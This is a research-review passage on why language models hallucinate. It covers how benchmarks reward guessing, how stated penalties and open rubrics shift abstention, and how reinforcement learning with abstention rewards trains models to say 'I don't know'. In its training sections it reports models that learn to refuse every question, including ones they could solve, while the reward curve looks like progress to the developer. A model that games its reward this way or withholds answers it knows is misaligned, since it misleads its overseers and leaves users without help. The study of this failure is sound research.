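Claude's different responses about Michael Batkin in plain text and in a chat show that abstention is indeed a learned pattern, but the trigger is what matters. A smoke alarm doesn't represent fire either, but it is useful because smoke and fire usually occur together. In the same way, weak patterns can be a useful sign that an answer will be wrong, even if they are not the same thing as ignorance.

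The evidence shows that a model can carry information about whether it knows an answer. P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, predicted success from the question alone, and the base models in Apple's study were calibrated without any training for it. Naboulsi's probe is the most direct evidence, because it distinguished invented citations from real ones in a model that was producing both. That model's fabrications therefore can't all be due to a lack of any internal difference between real and invented citations. The probe does not show that the model uses this difference, or could easily learn to.

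OpenAI's published SimpleQA results for two small models also suggest that a model can partly tell when it does not know. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%, so it was right on 46% of the questions it answered. If its abstentions had been unrelated to what it knew, it would have scored about 46% by answering everything, nearly twice o4-mini's score. It is more likely that most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong.

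Ackermann and Emanuilov connected a language model to a "Licensing Oracle", a program that checks each answer against a database and blocks any it can't confirm. On questions about US rivers and about philosophers, no false answers got through. This shows that a checker with access to the facts can stop errors, but not that it is the only way to reduce them. They also report that models prompted or fine-tuned to abstain still gave false answers, so the internal signals are imperfect, but this doesn't mean they are absent.

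The objection is strongest where the training text is misleading. If a falsehood is common in that text, a model may give it a high probability and repeat it consistently, and its internal activity may look the same as it does for a fact. Rewarding abstention won't help much there, because nothing marks the answer as doubtful. The familiarity signal in Claude and the general truth probe, which failed on citations, have a milder form of the same limitation. Both track features that usually accompany correct answers, and they can fail when the type of question changes.

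### Is it easier for a small model?

OpenAI argues that small models can also recognise their limits. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be. OpenAI adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

The example is sound, but it describes the easiest case, because complete ignorance of a language is obvious from the first few words of a question. Small models also have partial knowledge of some subjects, and on those they face the same difficulty as large models.

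The Apple results support the claim about calibration, since tiny base models were as well calibrated as large ones. But calibration alone isn't enough for a model to choose which questions to answer. Suppose a small model is right on 10% of a set of questions and gives each answer a confidence of 10%. It is perfectly calibrated and can avoid every error by declining every question, but it can't pick out the ones it would have got right. A model with the same accuracy and better discrimination could answer some of the questions it would get right and decline the rest.

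The evidence suggests that larger models are better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In the 2022 experiments, larger models judged their own answers more accurately in almost every case, and P(IK) transferred better to new tasks. They improved even though their own answers were harder to judge. Models of every size found it easier to classify small models' answers as right or wrong than large models' answers, presumably because more capable models make more plausible mistakes. The experiments stopped at 52 billion parameters and mostly used base models, so they are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

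Scale may therefore improve a model's ability to tell what it doesn't know, even though larger models don't reliably guess less. Post-training and the prompt affect whether the model acts on that ability. Naboulsi's post-trained models fabricated citations about twice as often when the prompt asked for sources, although their parameters did not change.

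## How tests reward guessing, and how stated penalties change that

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same score as a wrong answer. Even a model that can partly tell when it doesn't know an answer gains nothing by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that the best way to maximize a score under this grading is never to abstain.

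### Why abstaining never pays

The proof assumes that every response scores either 1 or 0, that abstaining always scores 0, and that at least one of a finite number of plausible answers would score 1. The test-taker may have any beliefs about which answers would score 1.

1. Each plausible answer has some probability of being right, according to the test-taker's beliefs.
2. At least one answer is right, so these probabilities add up to at least 1.
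3. A finite list of numbers can't add up to 1 unless at least one of them is above zero.
4. An answer's expected score is its probability of being right. The answer from step 3 therefore has an expected score above zero, while an abstention always scores exactly zero.

For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average by guessing a date. On 365,000 such questions, it would gain about 1,000 points and make about 364,000 false statements. A model that answered "I don't know" every time would score zero.

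The result doesn't cover questions whose right answer is "I don't know", which a few benchmarks include. One such question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct option is that nobody can tell.

How much a test rewards guessing also depends on the question format. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that a blind guess beats abstaining on a multiple-choice question, whereas on an open question the model needs at least a slight clue. A blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average when there are four options, but almost nothing when there are millions of possible answers, although a wrong answer still loses no points.

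The proof is about the best strategy for a test. A language model doesn't choose its answers to raise its score, but the proof is still relevant because developers use benchmark scores to choose among training data, architectures and algorithms. If one version of a model guesses and another abstains, the one that guesses will usually score better.

### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

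Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score p − L(1 − p) by answering. This is better than abstaining if

p − L(1 − p) > 0, so p(1 + L) > L, so p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. Here are the choices for a model that is 60% sure of its answer:

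| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

Ordinary accuracy corresponds to the first row and the net score to the second.

A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. If t is 0.75, a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers and gets 0.75 if it abstains. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts these scores to the penalty scale, so both scales rank models in the same order. Kalai and colleagues use the reward version in their main experiment because they find its incentive easier to understand.

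*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, in which the threshold is subtracted from the score for every answer. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15, a mistake loses 0.85 and an abstention earns zero. The paper cautions that the rule creates an incentive but does not give the model knowledge of how likely it is to be right. A model that is wrongly 95% sure of an answer will give it under all of these penalties.

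### Reject options and negative marking

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the rule of answering only when confidence exceeds a threshold set by the penalties to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Chow studied pattern recognition, where a machine can reject an input instead of classifying it. A machine that reads handwritten postcodes might pass an unclear envelope to a human sorter, because that costs less than sending the letter to the wrong city.

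Exams for people have long used negative marking for the same purpose. Until 2016, the American SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. With L = 1/4, the threshold is 20%, which is the chance that a blind guess among five options is right. Blind guessing therefore gained nothing on average, but a student who could rule out one option had a 25% chance of being right and gained on average by guessing, even without being confident in the answer.

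Negative marking also makes a score depend on more than knowledge. On that version of the SAT, a student who left a question blank whenever she was less than half sure would have scored lower than a bolder classmate who knew the same amount. A language model's low net score can likewise come from ignorance or from poor decisions about when to answer.

### What the main benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks treat uncertainty. They took the benchmarks from four leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests and have three tests in common. The other two each cover a single test, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

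| Benchmark | Task | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA | Multiple-choice questions | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | Mathematics problems | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR | Reasoning tasks | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions, such as using no commas | None intended |
| SWE-bench | Fixing faults in real software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of fields | None |
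| WildBench | Responding to real user chats | A little |

On SWE-bench, for example, a model that admits it can't find the fault gets the same zero as one that submits a broken repair.

Even WildBench, the only exception, may encourage guessing. A language model grades each response from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and this would probably include "I don't know". A fair response with some problems, which can include hallucinations, gets 5 or 6.

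Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that this does not measure hallucination. A model that got every question wrong but stated 0% confidence in each answer would have a perfect calibration error of zero. If it got every question right with the same stated confidence, it would have the worst possible error, although it never hallucinated.

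They conclude that another specialised hallucination benchmark won't help much while these tests dominate, and that the main tests should change instead. The review supports their claim that the best-known tests reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much this affects the models that companies release. At least one company has released a model that abstains even though this lowers its accuracy.

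### Two models that change places

That model is OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues compared it with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first gave the models the questions alone, then added an instruction to guess if unsure because only correct answers would earn credit.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
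| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, with instruction to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, with instruction to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the questions alone, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead. It was never the less knowledgeable model, and its lower accuracy came from declining questions on which o4-mini guessed. (These percentages come from a new run and differ somewhat from the ones OpenAI published in 2025, but the ranking on accuracy is the same.)

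The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained when it would have been wrong. The instruction made it answer a further 61.7% of the questions, which added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 of wrong ones. If its other answers stayed about the same, only around 9% of the answers it had been withholding were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. Its abstentions removed about ten wrong answers for every right one, but a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would reflect only the lost right answers.

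### Open rubrics

The instruction to guess is an example of an open rubric, which tells the model how its answers will be scored. Kalai and colleagues recommend adding the scoring rule to the questions in existing benchmarks. For a net score, the addition could explain that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Ordinary benchmarks have closed rubrics, which don't give the model the size of the penalty even when they subtract points for errors.

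Evaluators can then test a model on the same questions with several penalties for wrong answers. A model that scores well at every penalty can guess when wrong answers lose no points and say "I don't know" more often as the penalty rises.

The experiment in the *Nature* article tested which kind of rubric would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method was a simple consistency check:

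1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model then sees both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the user gets the first answer. If they don't, the user gets "I don't know".

In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models of the time on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without the check. Each cell below gives the average score without the check and then with it.

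| | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The second column scores the same responses with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so the difference between the columns is the share of wrong answers. The check cut that share from 28% to 9% for Gemini, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok and from 30% to 20% for Claude. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three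 of the four models.

Under the open rubric, the check raises every score, including the one with no penalty for errors. This is partly because the researchers changed the procedure for the no-penalty case. Abstaining is pointless there, so when the model's two answers disagreed, it chose the better one instead of abstaining. The gains of one or two points in that column therefore come from an extra attempt at the question, not from abstention.

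Stating the penalty also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22 at L = 1. But for all four models, the check under a closed rubric did about as well as the stated penalty alone, or better. Using both gave the best scores.

The team repeated the test with penalties of 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, with one exception, and the check again improved every score. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have done better by abstaining from every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right with a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% with a penalty of 9.

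All four models were finished products with default settings, and nobody had trained them on open rubrics. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of rubric can reverse a developer's decision about one method, but not that developers would respond to new rubrics by building models that hallucinate less.

### Announcing payoffs to a model that stays the same

People who use a commercial model can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much that achieves. They asked the model to state its confidence, told it the payoffs, and gave it five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has the higher expected payoff when p − (1 − p)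 > 0.4, so the model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure.

The main test used PopQA, Mallen and colleagues' set of questions about popular and obscure subjects. Whenever the model abstained, it then had to give its best guess, so that the researchers could tell whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

| GPT-5 mini on PopQA | Questions answered | Wrong, of answers given |
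|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 97% | 53% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% |
| The full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% |

The full prompt reduced wrong answers from about 52% to 20% of all questions and right answers from about 45% to 36%, so the net score rose from about −6 to 16. Simply permitting the model to abstain produced an even lower share of errors, but GPT-5 mini then withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right, compared with 19% under the full prompt. Given the same permission, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

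The model still answered too often for the payoffs in its prompt. Based on the published figures, it would have averaged about 0.34 points per question, up from about −0.05 when given only the question, but always abstaining would have earned 0.40. Kalai and colleagues found the same overconfidence at high penalties.

Stating the payoffs in the prompt made the model abstain more. When Zong and colleagues removed them, the share of questions it answered rose from 56% to 76%, and the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 36% to 43%. Stating its confidence helped the model choose which questions to skip. When they kept the payoffs but didn't ask for a confidence figure, it answered only 25% of the questions and withheld many correct answers.

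In runs of GPT-5 mini without the five principles, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which should make a model answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The share of answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced that share to 28.5%. With that reward, abstaining scores far more than a correct answer, yet the model still gave about two-thirds of the answers it had right. It evidently responded to the offer of a reward for abstaining without working out which choice would score highest.

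### Do models use the stated number?

Stated penalties worked less well in other tests. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and that they could abstain. The questions came from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. The penalty made almost no difference. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewarded any answer over none.

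That conclusion is too strong in general, since stated rules did change how often the four models abstained on SimpleQA and how often GPT-5 mini did on PopQA. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because those two tests ask for obscure facts, and a model may be better at detecting an unfamiliar name than a mistake in its own solution to a mathematics problem. The wording may also matter, because both of the more successful prompts offered credit for abstaining. However, a small side test by Kalai and colleagues gave similar results with penalties instead of credit.

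Moon separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the threshold. He tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the same kind of rule as Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

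Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 90%, unless its confidence in its answer has changed. One version broke rules like this on 40% of the questions. Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they didn't have to estimate it themselves, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

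These models were much smaller than the commercial ones, which did abstain more at higher thresholds. On a related set of questions, Moon's final versions did not detectably abstain more at 90% than at 75%. Greater capability may therefore help a model follow a stated rule, though the two groups also differ in their training. A rise in abstention after a rule is added to the prompt doesn't prove that the model is applying the rule, so a test needs at least two thresholds to check that.

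Developers can also ask the model for a confidence figure and have a separate program withhold answers below a cut-off. Zong and colleagues found that with a cut-off set to let through the same 56% of questions as the full prompt, 32% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong, compared with 36% for the prompt. On the other two models, the prompt did better. The cut-off also has to suit the questions. Moon adjusted one on trivia questions, and when he applied it to PopQA with a threshold of 75%, it did worse than telling the models they could reply "I abstain".

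### Objections to open rubrics

People rarely tell a chatbot how bad an error would be, so an open-rubric test differs from ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues grant that closed rubrics are more realistic in this respect. A company could write a threshold into a product's standing instructions, high for medical advice and low for a quiz game. That would work only if the model followed the threshold, and open rubrics test whether it does.

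A related worry is that a model might learn to abstain only when a prompt mentions scoring. The results at L = 1 give some reason for this worry, because GPT-5 and Grok 4 both scored much lower without the rule. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students, who guess more in exams than in everyday life because they know when they are taking one. In their view, closed accuracy tests keep models permanently in exam mode, while an open rubric lets a model reserve guessing for particular occasions. This is a hope about future training that no experiment has yet confirmed. Testers can guard against the risk by also reporting how often a model answers wrongly when the prompt contains no rule.

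Some errors also do more harm than others. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm, but inventing the weight limit of a lift could kill someone. A single penalty for a whole benchmark ignores this, and the 50% threshold behind the net score is no more correct than any other. Testing at several penalties accounts for differences in harm between questions, but not between wrong answers to the same question. For example, a model gets the same score for overstating the lift's limit, which is dangerous, as for understating it, which is only inconvenient.

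Finally, none of the three categories fits a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912, but check", which a user may find more helpful than a bare date or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues would like tests to handle such language. Graders currently have to put hedged answers into one of the categories, so the score depends partly on how strict the grader is. Asking for a numerical confidence avoids this, but it brings back the problem that a model that is always wrong can have zero calibration error.

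### Who has adopted penalties

By late 2026, some evaluators subtracted points for errors, but many did not. Artificial Analysis uses the score after these deductions as the main result of its AA-Omniscience test. The prompt invites models to abstain but doesn't state the size of the penalty, so the rubric is only partly open.

The firm also runs a version of the Legal Agent Benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, which has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. The current version checks each piece of work against the task's source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A model that declines the task also gets no credit, so the rule encourages models to leave out doubtful claims but gives them no reason to decline a task they can't do.

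Artificial Analysis lists about 40 benchmarks, and only these two have short descriptions that mention hallucination. The list still includes several benchmarks from the 2025 review, such as MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. It also includes the most difficult questions from GPQA and a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam.

Anthropic used the net score in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results. Kalai and colleagues cite that use as their example of the measure. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. They don't give numbers for that ranking, so they don't specify how sure a model should be before it answers.

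## Training a model with a reward for abstaining

Zong and colleagues used prompts to explain how answers would be scored, but prompts don't change a model's parameters. Reinforcement learning applies the scores during training, so the model may learn to say "I don't know" even when the prompt doesn't mention scoring. This has worked in several experiments on open models, but in others a similar reward produced a model that never abstained or one that refused every question.

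### How a reward changes what a model does

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each training question, it goes through four steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, choosing its words partly at random.
2. A checker, which can be a simple program or a second language model, gives each response a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's advantage.
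4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Otherwise, only the comparison within the group matters.

A binary reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. A three-way reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, like the net score. Here is how far "I don't know" falls above or below the group's average under each reward, before the division in step 3:

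| Eight responses to one question | Binary reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | −1.25 | −0.375 |
| 2 correct, 4 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 0 correct, 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | 0 | +0.75 |

Under the binary reward, an abstention earns the same as a wrong answer, so it never scores above average. Under the three-way reward, it scores above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, so training favours abstaining on those questions.

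### The same model with two rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained the same models with each reward, so the main difference was the value of an abstention. The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions, and in the main version the model also received documents that a search had retrieved. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions:

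| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 | 85% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 | 99% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | 45% |

(Wei and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the wrong-answer share. The last column follows Artificial Analysis' definition.)

The binary reward made the model more accurate and almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points compared with the binary reward. On hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the binary reward answered nearly all of them wrong.

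An older method, R-Tuning (2023), uses supervised examples instead of rewards. It finds the questions a model can't answer, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the result. In Wei and colleagues' version, a question counted as unknown if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. R-Tuning cut Qwen2.5-7B's share of wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, averaged across four sets of questions without documents, but accuracy also fell from 22.7% to 9.8%. One weakness is that the labels reflect what the model could answer before training, which changes as it learns. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it keeps scoring new responses from the current model.

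### The abstention reward as a dial

The reward for abstaining sets a threshold for answering, just as a stated penalty does. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability p of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried four values of r on two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B. The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four options, to which the team added "I don't know". Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training:

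| Reward for abstaining | Answer only if p is above | Granite (2 billion parameters) | Qwen (4 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Before training, Granite was right on about 47% of the questions when it had to answer. If its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well, a threshold of 50% puts most questions just below the line, which would explain the jump in abstentions from 7% to 78%. Qwen started at 67.5%, so the same threshold had a much smaller effect. A reward that works for one model can therefore make a less accurate model abstain on most questions.

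Abstaining more did not always lead to better decisions. With the "I don't know" option but no training, Qwen had a net score of about 38. Training with r = 0 lowered the score to about 29, because correct answers fell by ten points while wrong answers barely fell. With r = 0.3, the score was 38 again. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

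When Wei and colleagues varied r for Llama 3.1 8B, the abstention rate changed more gradually. The model abstained on 15.4% of questions at r = −0.5, 24.0% at r = 0 and 33.7% at r = 0.5. They conclude that the neutral reward is best because it gave the highest net score. But the net score also counts an abstention as 0, so this comparison favours the neutral reward. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with r = 0.5 scores higher, with about 52 points to 49.

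Changing the abstention reward can also have almost no effect. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models retrained with different abstention rewards answered nearly the same share of questions. The formula gives the best decision for a model that knows its chances of being right, but a trained model may not end up following it.

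*TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward that varies with difficulty, on the grounds that a fixed 50% threshold treats all questions alike. If a model gets a fraction p of its attempts at a question right, abstaining earns 1 − 2p, which is +1 when every attempt fails and −1 when every attempt succeeds. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is still the better choice only when p is below 50%, although the method strengthens the incentive to make the better choice on each question.

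### How training gets stuck

With GRPO, a model learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses. If all eight responses earn the same reward, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. This makes it hard for the model to leave either extreme.

Reinforcement learning can't reward abstention if the model never abstains. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems. After Jha and colleagues trained it with r = −0.25, it never abstained, although its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%. They also tried fine-tuning Granite before reinforcement learning, using examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with r = −0.5, this version abstained on 39% of problems, but it got only 35% right and 26% wrong. Compared with the version that never abstained,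 its share of correct answers was 31 points lower, while its share of wrong answers was 8 points lower.

The opposite failure is a model that abstains on everything. *KARL* (2026) traces it to the early stages of training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, any reward for abstaining that exceeds the reward for an error makes abstention more likely. If abstention increases faster than the model learns to answer, the groups eventually contain only abstentions, and learning stops.

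A poor checker can have the same effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based program, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. Such a program can reject a correct answer because of its wording, so the model earns less reward for answering than it should.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains the collapse mathematically. Suppose the model answers with probability P and training adjusts an internal score that determines P. A small adjustment to the score changes P in proportion to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. This factor shrinks both the push from the reward and the pull back towards the starting model that developers rely on to prevent such drift.

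In their analysis, the collapse requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average, the decisions on different questions must share parameters, and the model must choose during training whether to abstain. Losses on hard questions then also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. The average reward rises towards zero as the model stops losing points, so the training curve looks like progress to a developer. Within ten training updates, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used in tests stopped answering questions it could still solve.

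Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem, because it can erase the penalty the developer chose. Consider a group with seven abstentions, each worth 0, and one answer. If the answer is wrong, its advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whether it loses 9 points or 1. If it is right and earns 1 point, its advantage is +√7. Errors and correct answers then have equal weight, so the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, although the threshold for a penalty of 9 should be 90%.

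*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics with different penalties for a wrong answer, and found that the model's willingness to abstain depended heavily on the size of the penalty. Below a critical penalty, the model kept answering, even on most problems where abstaining had a higher expected reward. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved before training.

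Training also improves the model's mathematics, so the outcome depends on whether its accuracy passes the threshold before it stops answering. At four times the critical penalty, answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 90% accuracy, and the model reached 80% in one run and 77% in another. The result was more useful at 1.25 times the critical penalty, where the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the others.

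### One reward on models of different sizes

Wei and colleagues also ran the comparison that bears most directly on scale and incentives. They applied the same three-way reward to models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The figures are for CRAG, before and after training:

| | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45% → 38% | 45% → 16% | 0 → 22 | 83% → 26% |
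| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 50% | 38% → 17% | 11 → 33 | 75% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56% → 58% | 27% → 18% | 29 → 40 | 62% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% → 49% | 45% → 22% | 2 → 27 | 85% → 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% → 57% | 44% → 19% | 5 → 37 | 85% → 45% |

Both size and the reward reduced errors. Before training with the reward, the largest Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, gave wrong answers to 27% of questions, and the smallest to 45%. The largest model answered more questions correctly and was also more likely to abstain when it couldn't. But the reward reduced the smallest model's wrong answers to 16%, well below the largest model's 27% before training.

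The large untrained model answered 56% of the questions correctly, compared with 38% for the small model, and had the higher net score. After training, all three Qwen models answered 16% to 18% of questions wrongly, but the larger ones answered many more correctly. In this experiment, the reward largely determined how many errors remained, while size determined how many questions the model could answer.

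The trained Qwen models' hallucination rates rise with size, from 26% to 44%, mainly because the larger models failed on fewer questions. The main limitations are that all the models had documents to consult and that even the largest was far smaller than the leading commercial models.

In a separate comparison, the reward reduced Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0%, averaged over four sets of questions. GPT-5 gave more wrong answers (28.3%) than the trained Llama, but it also gave many more correct ones and had a higher net score, 36.8 compared with 29.9.

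Given these results, a change in training is a plausible reason why the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini models fell sharply, but the benchmark results alone can't establish that training was a reason.

### Better abstention or better answers?

A model trained with the three-way reward can improve by choosing more carefully which questions to skip or by getting better at answering. Zhang and colleagues separated these two effects by comparing methods that answered the same share of questions.

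Error rates alone can mislead. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes fewer errors, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% it was surest of.

One comparison tested TruthRL against the same models before training, with a separate program withholding their doubtful answers. When the program used the probability of the answer's words, about 59% of the answers it withheld were wrong. When it used whether repeated answers agreed in meaning, 84.6% were wrong. Similarly, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions the original model had got wrong. The trained model was therefore no better at choosing what to skip than a good consistency check on the untrained one. Its remaining advantage was that it gave more correct answers.

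Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and used a probe that read their internal activity to decide when they should abstain. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this approach's error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage is small, but a developer can adjust the probe's cut-off without retraining the model. Accuracy training often weakened the models' confidence signals, so the team had to retrain the probe afterwards.

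These results narrow the case for rewarding abstention during training. A developer who wants fewer wrong answers has to make abstention possible somewhere in the system, but training the model with a reward for saying "I don't know" is only one way.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach has the model answer every question and rewards it for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

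R = c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions. It produces these rewards:

| | Confidence 90% | Confidence 50% | Confidence 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.25 | 0 |

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected value of the squared term is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting this from p gives the expected reward:

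p² − (q − p)².

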